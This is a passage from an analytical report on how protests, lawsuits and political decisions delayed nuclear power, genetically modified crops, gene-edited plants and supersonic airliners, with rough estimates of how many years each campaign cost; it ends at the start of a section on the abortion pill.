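*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) makes the strongest case that an accident caused the slowdown. It compares the yearly growth in working reactors before and after the 1986 Chernobyl accident in 34 countries that had built reactors. In democracies, growth fell by between 0.7 and 1.2 reactors per country per year, depending on which other factors the calculation included. In other countries it fell by about 0.3, or not at all in the simplest version.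 The average democracy had been adding about one reactor a year, so growth nearly stopped.

The American part of the sudden worldwide drop in reactor openings in 1986 probably owes more to events of the 1970s than to Chernobyl. American orders had ceased by 1979, as Benson notes, and a reactor took ten or eleven years to plan and build, so the last plants would have opened around 1990 with none to follow, whatever happened in Ukraine. That makes it hard to accept the conclusion economist Alex Tabarrok drew from the paper's data in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), that Chernobyl ended reactor construction in the United States. The long build time also makes the worldwide drop hard to attribute to the accident, since a utility that decided against a new reactor in 1986 would have reduced openings in the 1990s. An accident can act faster by slowing plants already under construction,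 and Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, does attribute the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies.

Makarin and colleagues also examined who took advantage of the fear. They matched donations from fossil-fuel companies to some 37,000 individual votes by members of Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Members who received more of this money were less likely than others to vote for nuclear power only after Chernobyl, and mainly when the vote was close. Newspapers with more fossil-fuel advertising printed more antinuclear articles, and British MPs sponsored by miners' unions began to speak against nuclear power more often.

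This is good evidence that nuclear power's competitors used the accident, but it covers votes on bills, so it doesn't show how many reactors they stopped. Their involvement also makes the protest movement's own effect harder to isolate. This report doesn't count companies defending their market as an organized campaign, but the two sometimes overlapped. In 1970 the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield gave $200,000 to Friends of the Earth, which opposed nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues couldn't trace such gifts systematically, because most environmental groups don't disclose them.

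Chernobyl changed opinions of nuclear power. In Finland the share of people with a positive view of it fell from 35 to 22 percent. Wind and rain scattered the fallout unevenly over Sweden, and *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic 2020) used this as a natural experiment. Areas with more fallout voted more heavily for the antinuclear Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. The difference remained after Mehic adjusted for earlier views on nuclear power.

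But a trigger event doesn't have the same effect everywhere. According to a blog of the Kennan Institute, which studies the former Soviet Union, countries closer to Chernobyl seem less troubled by the memory. Ukraine itself came to get more than half its electricity from reactors. Worldwide nuclear capacity kept rising after 1986, though more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026).

### Looking for the effect of protest itself

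Giugni directly tested whether protest affected nuclear power from 1975 to 1995. He counted American antinuclear protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the New York Times, then checked whether years with more protest were followed by years with fewer construction permits or less nuclear electricity. Neither relationship was statistically significant. Protest in one year also did not predict more public opposition to new plants in the next.

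The result is evidence against a large, immediate effect of street protest, but only weak evidence against a smaller or slower one. Giugni had only about 20 yearly data points, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a one-year lag is very short for plants that took a decade to build. Permits are also a poor measure after 1979, because protest can't reduce orders that have already stopped. Giugni notes that protest collapsed after Three Mile Island partly because the industry had nearly collapsed, leaving the movement without a target. His count also leaves out lawsuits and hearings, where Cohen found the delays. That leaves his joint-effect thesis, that protest needs allies or public support at the same time to have an effect.

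Benson compared American states instead. Among reactors begun mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, those in states with policies one standard deviation more liberal (a typical difference in state politics) cost about 20 percent more and took about 8 percent longer to build. Eight percent of the worldwide average construction time of 91 months is about seven months. Benson found no significant link between state politics and coal plants, which suggests that liberal states weren't simply expensive places to build.

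That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the coal estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the nuclear one. Benson also had no direct measure of opposition to each plant. The closest measure in the data, the number of registered environmental groups in a state, had no significant link to cost or construction time. Benson's results are therefore consistent with sympathetic officials slowing plants down, but they don't show that organized groups made the officials do it.

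### Similar reactors, different countries

Most comparative studies of antinuclear movements use some of the same four countries: France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, extended the comparison to 18 rich democracies and measured how far each fell short of its planned nuclear capacity before Chernobyl. He found that the movement's effect depended on public opinion, splits within the political elite, political institutions and its own demands. Kolb expected opponents to do better where they only had to prevent a first reactor, as in Denmark, Ireland and Norway, because nobody there had yet invested heavily in one.

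France and West Germany both built mainly pressurized water reactors, the most common type, and both had large protests. The French state owned the main utility and ordered reactors in batches after the oil shock of 1973, and by 1985 France had 43 in operation. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated at Creys-Malville in 1977, and a protester died, but the program didn't change. Local resistance helped stop one plant, at Plogoff in Brittany, but only after François Mitterrand, who had promised to cancel it, won the presidency in 1981.

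West German opponents could appeal to state governments and administrative courts. In 1975 they occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border, and the reactor was never built. Courts held up construction at Brokdorf, near Hamburg, for about four years, but that reactor opened in 1986, a few months after Chernobyl. The contrast with France fits Kitschelt's argument that political institutions affect what a campaign can achieve. It fits a simple cost explanation less well, because both countries had good reasons to replace the imported oil they depended on.

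Austria is the clearest case of protest, rather than accidents or cost, stopping a reactor. The country had finished its first reactor, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, when a referendum in November 1978 rejected it by 50.5 percent to 49.5, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Cost can't explain the decision, because the utility had already spent the money, and no major accident had happened yet. The plant never opened, so the delay so far is 48 years. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted at resigning if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote against a plant that many of them might otherwise have accepted. With a result this close, the campaign and Kreisky's mistake could each have been decisive.

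Sweden's movement won a commitment to end nuclear power, which sounded like a bigger victory but caused much less delay. All three options in a 1980 referendum involved an eventual exit, and parliament set 2010 as the final date. That gave later governments 30 years in which to change their minds. Sweden still completed the 12 reactors in its program and had closed only two of them by 2010, when parliament allowed replacements.

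In Spain a newly elected Socialist government imposed a moratorium in 1984 and froze five reactors under construction. Campaigners had held mass protests, above all against the Lemóniz plant in the Basque Country, but the armed separatist group ETA had also bombed the site and murdered its chief engineer. The utilities were deep in debt and had overestimated demand, so it isn't possible to say with any confidence how much peaceful campaigners contributed to the moratorium.

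### Germany's exit

Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. The sequence of laws leading to the exit shows that neither the anti-nuclear movement nor the Fukushima accident was enough on its own to cause it.

Germany's Green Party grew partly out of the antinuclear protests of the 1970s and entered the national government in 1998 as the junior partner of the Social Democrats. The coalition negotiated a nuclear phase-out with the utilities and made it law in 2002. The law limited each reactor to a fixed amount of electricity, equal to about 32 years of operation, so the last would close in the early 2020s. In 2010 a conservative-led government under Angela Merkel extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Merkel shut the oldest reactors within days. Huge demonstrations followed, and the Greens won the state of Baden-Württemberg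 two weeks after the accident. Parliament then set a 2022 deadline for closing the last reactors, which the government extended by a few months during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Fukushima shortened the average reactor's operating life by about 12 years compared with the 2010 law, but by almost nothing compared with the 2002 law, which had nearly the same final dates. The movement had most of its effect earlier, by helping to create a party that could write an exit into law and by keeping the issue in public debate until an accident made Merkel's extension untenable. Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* gives a rough guess that campaigners raised the chance of the exit by 10 to 30 percentage points. If that is right, campaigning accounts for about one to four of the 12 years lost per reactor.

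Reactors in other countries replaced little of the lost output, because a power plant mostly serves its own region, but other fuels replaced part of it. Makarin and colleagues cite research that found air pollution rose after Germany closed half its reactors, because fossil-fuel plants burned more fuel.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Several of these halts have since weakened. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law that required an exit from nuclear power. The same month President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In January 2026 the owner of the Fukushima plant began restarting a reactor elsewhere in Japan, its first since the disaster. But Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. Most people who voted in a referendum that August favored restarting it, but turnout was too low for the measure to pass.

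In the United States the new demand comes largely from AI. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Google made a similar deal in October 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, and in January 2026 Meta announced agreements with several nuclear companies. These deals support Ehrlich's ranking of disappointing demand as the largest cause of delays to American reactors in the 1970s, because demand from a few very large customers is now bringing closed reactors back.

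A country can legalize nuclear power again much faster than it can get electricity from it. Restarting an intact reactor takes a few years, and building a new one often takes a decade or more. Germany is dismantling its plants, so if it reversed its phase-out it would have to build new ones.

### How much of the delay belongs to the campaigns

For an average American plant of the 1970s, hearings added at most about four months. Court rulings and referendums during construction added about three more, and the Calvert Cliffs decision added up to 11. Together, these account for roughly four to 18 months of the increase of about four years in the time a reactor took to complete. A plant that faced a well-funded challenge over accident risks could lose more than two years. These totals combine studies with different samples, and the upper end attributes the whole Calvert Cliffs delay to campaigners,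 although the ruling also depended on an environmental law passed by Congress.

The delay attributable to campaigns varies far more between whole countries. It was close to zero for the French program and a few years per reactor in Germany, but it could be most of five decades in Austria.

The largest disagreement is about the 45-year American halt that ended in 2023. If campaigns raised the chance of that halt by 5 percentage points, their expected share of the delay is about two years, and if they raised it by 20 points, it is nine years. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the actual increase. Mass protest is unlikely to have caused the collapse in orders, because it was rare until 1976 and cancellations already exceeded new orders in 1975. Lawsuits and interventions came early enough to have contributed, and they made contested plants about 10 percent more expensive when utilities were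 looking for reasons to cancel. The dispute is over how many of those plants utilities would have canceled without the extra cost.

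## Genetically modified crops: did Europe's resistance slow the world?

Crops are a better test of displacement than nuclear reactors, because grain can be shipped cheaply across oceans and electricity can't. In the mid-1990s, companies such as Monsanto began selling seeds that carried genes from other species. Most of these genes make crops resistant to weedkiller or toxic to the insects that eat them. American farmers adopted the seeds within a few years, but nearly all European farmers still plant conventional ones.

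### How opposition became a halt

Activists had questioned the safety of modified crops since the 1980s but had little effect, partly because few Europeans had heard of the technology. In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people were probably catching a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. American shipments of modified soybeans reached Europe the same year, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced Dolly, the first sheep cloned from an adult. None of these events was evidence that modified crops were dangerous, but between 1996 and 1999 opposition to the crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

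The protests were small. Activists dressed as superheroes occupied Monsanto's offices, others undressed at the World Food Summit, and the press covered both. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998, but between March 1998 and spring 1999 the major supermarket chains removed modified ingredients from their products. Murphy and Levidow attribute the removals to the protests in the *Introduction* to their book on the transatlantic dispute. The chains gave up little, because the crops made food only slightly cheaper to produce and had no other benefit for shoppers.

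Governments also acted, using a safeguard clause in EU law that let a country temporarily ban a crop the EU had already approved. Austria, Luxembourg and France were among the first to use it. The EU's scientists found no new evidence for Austria's ban, but Mann (1999) reported for Reuters that the European Commission, the EU's executive, was unlikely to take any of the three countries to court soon. By early 2004 nine such bans were still in place, and the scientists had judged all of them unjustified.

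Campaigners were only partly responsible for this. Pew Charitable Trusts attributes European wariness to a series of food scares unrelated to modified crops. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, instead emphasizes a wider change in how European politicians handled risk. Both explanations are plausible, but neither fully explains why Europeans distrusted modified crops but accepted similar genetic techniques in medicine. One reason is that medicines offered patients an obvious benefit. Another is that campaigners had spent a decade building a coalition of environmental, consumer, religious and farming groups against the crops, and by the late 1990s several governments included Green ministers who agreed with them. The case fits Giugni's joint-effect thesis well, because protest, public opinion and political allies came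 together within about three years.

### How five governments could stop fifteen

A company that wanted to sell a modified crop in the EU applied to the authority of one member country. If that authority approved and no other country objected, the company could sell the crop throughout the EU. If any country maintained an objection, the decision went to a committee of all the governments. If the committee didn't agree, it went to the governments' ministers, who needed a qualified majority, a large majority of votes weighted by each country's size. *Question and Answers on the regulation of GMOs in the EU* (2004), a Commission memo reposted by Times Higher Education, describes the procedure.

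In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would act to suspend new authorizations until the EU had rules for labeling modified products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they held 30 of the 87 weighted votes, and 26 were enough to block a majority. Europaudvalget's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a Danish parliamentary document, also includes a milder statement in which seven other governments promised not to authorize any product until it was shown to be harmless. Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither statement.

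Even when governments blocked a majority, the Commission could legally approve a product by itself if the ministers failed to act within three months. For almost five years it chose not to. In June 1999 The Independent quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that "there isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products." According to InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel later found that approvals had failed because of the five governments, the Commission or both.

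The way the halt ended suggests that the Commission's part in it was essential. In April 2004 the ministers considered a modified sweet corn from the Swiss company Syngenta. Six countries voted for it, six voted against and three abstained, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004). That was far short of a qualified majority, yet the Commission approved the corn three weeks later. The governments were about as divided as before, but the labeling and tracing rules the five had demanded were now in force, so the Commission had a defensible reason to overrule the objectors.

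### How long the halt lasted

Accounts of the moratorium give different dates because they count from different events.

| From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Last approval of a live modified plant, October 1998 | First new approval, May 2004 | 5 years 7 months |
| Declaration by five governments, June 1999 | Creation of the WTO panel, August 2003 | 4 years 2 months |
| Last field crop approved for growing, April 1998 | Next field crop approved for growing, March 2010 | Nearly 12 years |

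The October 1998 approval was for two varieties of carnation, according to a chronology from GMWatch (2004), a campaign group. In their WTO complaint, the United States, Canada and Argentina said the moratorium began that month. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case summary from the American trade representative's office, explains that the panel accepted only the period from June 1999. That period ends in the month the WTO set up the panel, so the figure in the second row is a minimum. The EU's lawyers denied that any moratorium existed, but the panel disagreed and found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in the complaint.

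For one product, a genetically modified sweet corn, the delay from slow science can be separated from the delay from politics. In February 1999, Syngenta's predecessor applied to sell the corn in the EU. Dutch assessors took 15 months to find it as safe as ordinary corn, other countries objected, and the EU's scientific committee agreed with the Dutch in April 2002. The dates are in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 May 2004* (2004). Of the 63 months between application and approval, 25 came after the committee finished. Officials used some of that time to write the labeling rules and validate a test for detecting the corn, but those were largely responses to the same opposition.

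If Harrison is right that the campaigners' effect was 30 to 50 percentage points, they were responsible for about 1.7 to 2.8 of the 5.6 years in the first row. That doesn't count what happened afterward. Syngenta decided not to sell its sweet corn in Europe after all (Times Higher Education, *Syngenta decides not to market GM product in the EU after all*). Six countries kept national bans on MON810, an insect-resistant corn that the EU had approved in 1998 (Farming News, *Questions and Answers on the EU's new approach*). In 2015 the EU gave its members an explicit right to refuse cultivation, and more than half of them used it.

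The WTO panel rejected all the national bans it examined because none was based on a proper risk assessment. Public distrust was certainly part of the motive, but Howse and Horn argue in *European Communities* that some of the bans also followed a serious second look at the EU's safety assessments.

### Europe and the United States compared

In 2018 American farmers planted about 75 million hectares of genetically modified crops, while European farmers planted about 0.1 million, most of it in Spain. Not all of this difference is delay, because much of the American area is soybeans and cotton, which Europe hardly grows, and insect-resistant corn pays off mainly where the insects it resists are serious pests, as they are in parts of Spain.

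Planted area, despite its flaws, is a better measure of what European opposition achieved than approval times are. *Trends in Genetically Engineered Crops' Approval Times* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2016) found that EU approvals took an average of 1,763 days, or nearly five years, between 1996 and 2015. American approvals averaged 1,321 days up to 1997 and 2,467 days from 1998 on, so the United States was slower for most of the period. But the American count includes field trials, and most EU approvals only let companies import a crop, not grow it. The averages also cover only completed approvals, so they leave out every application that a company abandoned.

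### The rest of the world kept planting

The area planted with modified crops worldwide nearly tripled during the European halt, from 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004, according to ISAAA, an organization that promotes the crops. Most of the growth was in the United States, Argentina, Canada and Brazil, but China had grown modified cotton since 1997 and India approved it in 2002.

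Brazil also halted modified soybeans, after a consumer group and Greenpeace won a court order in 1998, but farmers in the south planted them anyway with seed smuggled from Argentina. The government gave in and legalized the harvest in 2003. The Western Producer's *Speedy GM approvals benefit Brazil* (2013) reports a Syngenta official's complaint that Brazil had approved 23 modified varieties in five years and the United States only seven.

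Much of the South American harvest goes to Europe. The EU kept importing the modified soybeans and corn it had approved before the halt, and it doesn't require a label on meat from animals that ate them. European shoppers who avoided modified ingredients in biscuits could still buy pork raised on modified soy. American farmers kept planting more modified crops even though exporters lost corn sales, which industry groups put at about $300 million a year in an estimate reported by CORDIS, an EU news service.

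Research moved as well. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would take its plant science division to the United States, so Europe lost the jobs but the work continued. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, attributes the move to slow European decisions, including 13 years to approve one BASF potato.

A rough calculation suggests that Europe's absence set the world total back by only a little over a year. EU farmers grow about 20 million hectares of corn, rapeseed and sugar beet, the crops most likely to have switched to modified seed. If half of that area had been planted with modified seed, the world total would have been 10 million hectares higher. During the halt, that total grew by about nine million hectares a year.

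That figure covers only crops already on sale. Wheat is the best candidate for a longer worldwide delay. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a weedkiller-resistant wheat after North American farmers warned that buyers in Europe and Japan might refuse their whole crop. No country grew modified wheat commercially until the early 2020s, when Argentina planted a different, drought-tolerant kind. Soybeans had avoided this problem because animals eat most of them, whereas wheat goes into bread that would need a label. Moving production abroad doesn't help when customers refuse the product. Monsanto also blamed a shrinking market for spring wheat, so European resistance doesn't explain the full gap of some 16 years or more.

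Europe may also have influenced poorer countries that sell it food. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States argued in the WTO case that the moratorium had contributed to decisions by some developing countries to restrict modified crops and research on them. The United States was a party to the dispute, and its claim is hard to test because those countries also had their own opponents of modified crops.

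### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the genetically modified crop whose delay could have caused the most deaths. Its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in countries where poor families eat little besides rice.

The figure of 1.42 million lost life years that David Ropeik used against Golden Rice's opponents comes from *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014). The two economists modeled a government deciding when to approve a technology with uncertain and irreversible effects, rather than observing campaigners delay anything. They calculated how large the costs of approval would have to seem for waiting to make sense. For India, this was at least $199 million a year over roughly a decade, which they interpreted as a measure of the opposition's power.

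The calculation assumes that India could have had the rice from the early 2000s. It therefore attributes the whole delay to the opposition, including any part that had other causes, such as plants that grew badly. The health benefit is also uncertain, because it depends on how many people would have eaten yellow rice and how much beta-carotene would have survived storage and cooking. Earlier estimates for India by Alexander Stein and colleagues ranged from about 200,000 to 1.4 million healthy life years saved annually.

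Golden Rice had real technical problems. The first version, from 2000, contained very little beta-carotene, and a much richer one followed only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that Asian farmers grow. The first line they chose yielded poorly in trials, so they switched to another around 2014. Protesters tore up a Philippine test plot in August 2013, but that can't explain the poor yields elsewhere. On this evidence, Glenn Stone was right that the rice wasn't ready in 2002, or for at least a decade afterward.

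Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors of Golden Rice, reasonably replies that regulation made the technical problems slower to solve. Regulators assess each genetic insertion separately, so developers have to commit early to one line and prepare a costly file on it. If the line fails, they start again. An ordinary breeder would have tried many lines at once. To the extent that campaigners made these rules strict, they also caused some of the technical delay, though nobody has worked out how much.

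Developers first applied for Philippine approval in 2017. The government cleared the rice as food in 2019 and, in July 2021, became the first in the world to let farmers grow it commercially. The wait was 19 years counting from 2002, Ropeik's date, and four counting from the first application.

Farmers then had the rice for less than three years. Greenpeace, a Philippine farmers' network and others sued, and in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the growing permit because it wasn't satisfied that the rice was safe. This is much better evidence that campaigners caused a delay than anything in the previous two decades, because farmers were already growing the rice when the campaigners' own lawsuit stopped them.

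### One eggplant, two countries

The same ruling revoked the Philippine permit for an eggplant that produces its own insecticide. The Indian seed company Mahyco developed the plant to resist a caterpillar that farmers otherwise spray against dozens of times a season. India's regulator cleared it in October 2009. After protests, the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, held public hearings in seven cities, and in February 2010 he announced a moratorium. State governments had also objected, and Ramesh said scientists didn't agree on the plant's safety. The moratorium was still in force 15 years later.

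Mahyco had meanwhile shared the technology with a public research institute in Bangladesh. Activists campaigned against it there too, but the agriculture minister, Matia Chowdhury, strongly supported it. The government approved the eggplant in October 2013. Twenty farmers planted it a few months later, and tens of thousands were growing it within several years. In a randomized trial by Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, farmers who received the modified seed had yields more than 40 percent higher than those of farmers with ordinary seed, and spent much less on pesticides.

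The comparison is unusually close because it involves the same gene, the same pest and neighboring countries. It supports the conditional view, since the clearest difference was the minister in charge. It also shows a limit of displacement as a measure. The worldwide delay was about four years because the neighboring country adopted the technology despite India's moratorium, but this didn't help Indian farmers who wanted the seed, and they could still be waiting.

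### Europe's new law on gene editing

European campaigners won another long delay in July 2018, when the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants were subject to the law that had kept older modified crops out. Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding genes from another species, and many breeders had expected the EU to exempt it. A French small farmers' union and eight other groups had argued in court against an exemption.

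The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and the European Parliament and national governments adopted them on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, they will apply from 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's decision. The campaign caused only part of that delay, since few edited crops were ready for sale in 2018 and someone else might have brought a similar case. Still, one lawsuit by groups with modest means probably delayed edited crops in Europe more than years of demonstrations could have.

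The new law divides edited plants into two categories. Plants whose changes are few and could have come from conventional breeding skip the old approval process, but their seed bags must carry a label. Plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment and an authorization, and countries can ban farmers from growing them. Organic farmers may use neither kind. Plants edited to tolerate weedkiller or produce an insecticide can't qualify for the easier category, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Those two traits made the first modified crops a commercial success, and the German seed company KWS notes in *Genome editing* that they bring farmers in other markets large gains in productivity.

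Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the law the most radical change to EU rules on modified organisms in three decades. Inf'OGM, a French site critical of the technology, sees it as deregulation of nearly all the new plants, passed despite fierce opposition. Opponents nearly delayed it further with late amendments that would have largely banned patents on edited plants, but these fell short of the required absolute majority. England loosened its own rules earlier, through a 2023 act and regulations in 2025. A court there has since let a challenge to those regulations proceed, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026), so campaigners may still cause more delay.

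None of this helps the crops that started the dispute. A company that wants European farmers to grow a plant with genes from another species must still get it approved under the 2001 system, and even then farmers can't grow it in countries that have opted out.

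## Supersonic airliners, the abortion pill and geoengineering experiments

A single decision can be enough to delay a technology, though Europe's halt on modified crops depended on several governments and a reluctant Commission. In 1973 an American agency banned civil supersonic flight over land, and the ban was still in force 53 years later. A French drug company kept the abortion pill mifepristone out of the United States for years by not applying to sell it there. Two university-led teams gave up the best-known outdoor tests for geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. After such a decision, opponents may be able to stop campaigning, because anyone who wants the technology has to get the decision reversed.

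### How Congress ended the American supersonic airliner

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a sonic boom, a sudden crack that can rattle windows across a strip up to 50 miles wide. In 1963 President Kennedy proposed an American supersonic transport, or SST, to compete with Concorde, which Britain and France had agreed to build the year before. The government was to pay most of the development cost, so Congress had to keep approving money for the plane, and opponents could stop it by persuading Congress to refuse.

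The government also produced much of the opponents' evidence. In 1964 the Air Force and the FAA, the federal aviation agency, sent fighters over Oklahoma City eight times a day for six months. Heppenheimer (1999), in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, reports that 90 percent of residents felt they could live with the sonic booms in the first three months, but only 73 percent did by the end. About 4,900 people filed damage claims, mostly for cracked plaster. The test was mild because the booms were weaker than an SST's and came only in daytime at known hours, and because the city had an Air Force base and a large FAA center. After further tests with bigger aircraft in 1966, the officials coordinating the program agreed almost at once that the SST could never fly supersonically over land.

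Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, divides the campaign into three phases. Until 1966 it was largely the work of the Swedish aviation engineer Bo Lundberg. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, then ran the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom from his house. The league never had more than a few thousand members, and it bought newspaper advertisements and supplied critics with arguments instead of organizing marches. In 1970 a national coalition that included the Sierra Club and other large groups took the campaign to Congress. It persuaded more than a dozen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, to criticize the plane's finances.

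Some of the campaign's evidence was faulty. During the last round of hearings, a scientist testified that 500 SSTs could cause 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, because water vapor from their engines would thin the ozone layer. Within months, new research showed that water vapor had almost no effect on ozone, although another scientist soon argued that nitrogen oxides from the engines would thin it.

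The House approved money for the SST by 13 votes in May 1970, the Senate refused it that December, and in March 1971 the House refused it too, by 215 to 204. A new procedure had put each member's vote on record, when more than 85 percent of the public opposed the plane in polls. In May the House voted by 201 to 195 to spend the shutdown money on continuing the SST, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST II* (1971), and President Nixon urged the Senate to do the same, but it refused.

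The program would have survived the March vote if six members had switched sides, so the campaign very probably made the difference, but the majority also depended on other causes. NASA's *Quieting the Boom*, a history of sonic boom research, notes that conservatives who disliked subsidies also opposed the plane. Boeing, the builder, could legally have continued with private money, but it was close to bankruptcy and already owed its banks more than $1 billion.

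### Noise or fuel?

Concorde shows what might have happened to the SST if Congress had kept funding it. At the end of January 1973, Pan Am dropped its options to buy Concorde, and TWA announced within minutes that it would probably do the same. Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat* gives the airline's reasons. Concorde burned two to three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. With spare parts it cost $46 million and seated at most 128 people, while a 747 cost $25 million and seated 375, so each Concorde seat cost at least five times as much. Pan Am thought it might have to charge 20 percent more than first class for a flight that reached Paris three hours sooner.

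The overland ban can't explain those figures, because nearly all of the route from New York to Paris is over the Atlantic. The FAA also didn't adopt the ban until March 27, eight weeks after Pan Am's decision. That timing is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the FAA had proposed a ban in 1970 and AFP (1973) described the final decision as long expected.

Airlines once held 74 options on Concorde. Only nine led to firm orders, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1976). All nine came from British Airways and Air France, which belonged to the governments that had paid for the plane. The builders needed to sell at least 150 aircraft to break even. They made 20, of which 14 flew commercially, according to Heritage Concorde.

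Noise campaigners delayed Concorde on its best route. New York's airport authority, under pressure from people living near Kennedy Airport, kept the plane out until the courts overruled it in October 1977. Service began that November, 18 months after the first flights to Washington. But no more airlines bought Concorde once New York was open. The American airline Braniff tried flying Concordes between Washington and Dallas, just below the speed of sound to comply with the overland ban, and gave up after little more than a year.

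NASA's history concludes that even a quieter boom would probably not have saved Boeing's SST. There is a reasonable case for blaming the ban on supersonic flight over land, because it threatened more than half the plane's forecast market. Boeing and the FAA had forecast sales of 500 if the plane could fly supersonically only over water and as many as 1,200 if it could do so anywhere, and longer production runs would have made each plane cheaper. But even the lower forecast was far too high. Concorde could fly supersonically over the oceans, and no privately owned airline bought one. Boeing's plane would have carried more people, but it would have reached airlines in the late 1970s, after the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

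The 1971 votes therefore delayed commercial service by much less than the narrow margins suggest. Suppose that without the campaign the program had a 60 percent chance of surviving, and that a surviving program had a one in five chance of producing a plane that airlines bought. The campaign then removed a 12 percent chance of American supersonic service, which over the 48 years since 1978 is an expected delay of about six years. If the chance of commercial success was one in twenty, the expected delay is about a year and a half. These probabilities are guesses, but a much longer delay is hard to defend for a plane whose nearest equivalent sold so badly.

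### A ban that needed no defenders

The ban on supersonic flight over land is a separate halt with a different history. In 1968 Congress ordered the FAA to control sonic booms. In November 1970 the SST's supporters in the Senate, who feared defeat, introduced a bill against overland booms, which passed unanimously but died in the House. Officials, supporters and opponents all expected a ban, so the FAA would probably have adopted one even if Shurcliff had never founded his league. If the campaign raised the chance of a ban by 10 to 30 percentage points, it accounts for about three to eight of the 27 years when Concorde was in service but couldn't fly supersonically over the United States.

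The ban lasted so long partly because the FAA limited speed rather than noise. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) says the agency wanted to protect people from booms in 1973 and had no objection to speed itself. But researchers couldn't say how loud a boom people would accept, so the ban covered even supersonic airliners that made no audible boom. The agency could grant exceptions only for research and testing.

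In 1970 NASA flew fighters past a tall instrumented tower in Nevada and confirmed that when a plane flies slightly faster than sound at the right height, its shock waves can bend upward before they reach the ground. An airline could not have used this technique in regular service over land.

Changing the rule required evidence about what the public would tolerate, and gathering that evidence required a quiet aircraft. Few investors would pay for an aircraft that nobody could legally fly on most American routes. Public research might have supplied the evidence, but officials were nervous about it. When NASA resumed supersonic work in 1972, people suspected that it was secretly reviving the SST. The agency renamed the program in 1974 and again in 1979, when it removed the word "aircraft." In 1990 the FAA proposed takeoff and landing noise limits for new supersonic planes, but it withdrew the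 proposal four years later because it wanted more research.

Keeping the ban in place during these decades took no protests or lawsuits. There was no supersonic industry, so there were few manufacturers or workers who would have gained from repeal. After Concorde retired in 2003, no supersonic airliner remained in service, and the ban could delay only the development of a new one. The Mercatus Center, a research center that favors lighter regulation, argues that the ban limits the potential market for companies that want to build supersonic planes. It surely does, but fuel costs also limit that market.

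The politics changed once such companies appeared. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, flew a small test plane faster than sound in January 2025 and reported that no audible boom reached the ground. It plans to build airliners in North Carolina, where it is eligible for at least $116 million in state and local incentives, according to AviationPros' *Boom Supersonic-friendly US Senate bill advances to floor debate*. Ted Budd, a US senator from the state, sponsored a bill to end the ban and presented it as a way to beat China. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban.

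The FAA's proposal followed in July 2026. It would permit any flight whose boom raises the air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one eighteenth of what designers expected from the SST. The House had passed a repeal bill in March, but the Senate had not acted, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026). Public comments closed on August 17, and the ban was still in force on August 25, when DLA Piper (2026) reviewed the rules. Trump's order sets a deadline of June 2027 for final noise standards. The ban long had no defenders, but it may now get some, because environmental and noise groups are preparing to oppose the repeal, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights*.

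### Twelve years without the abortion pill

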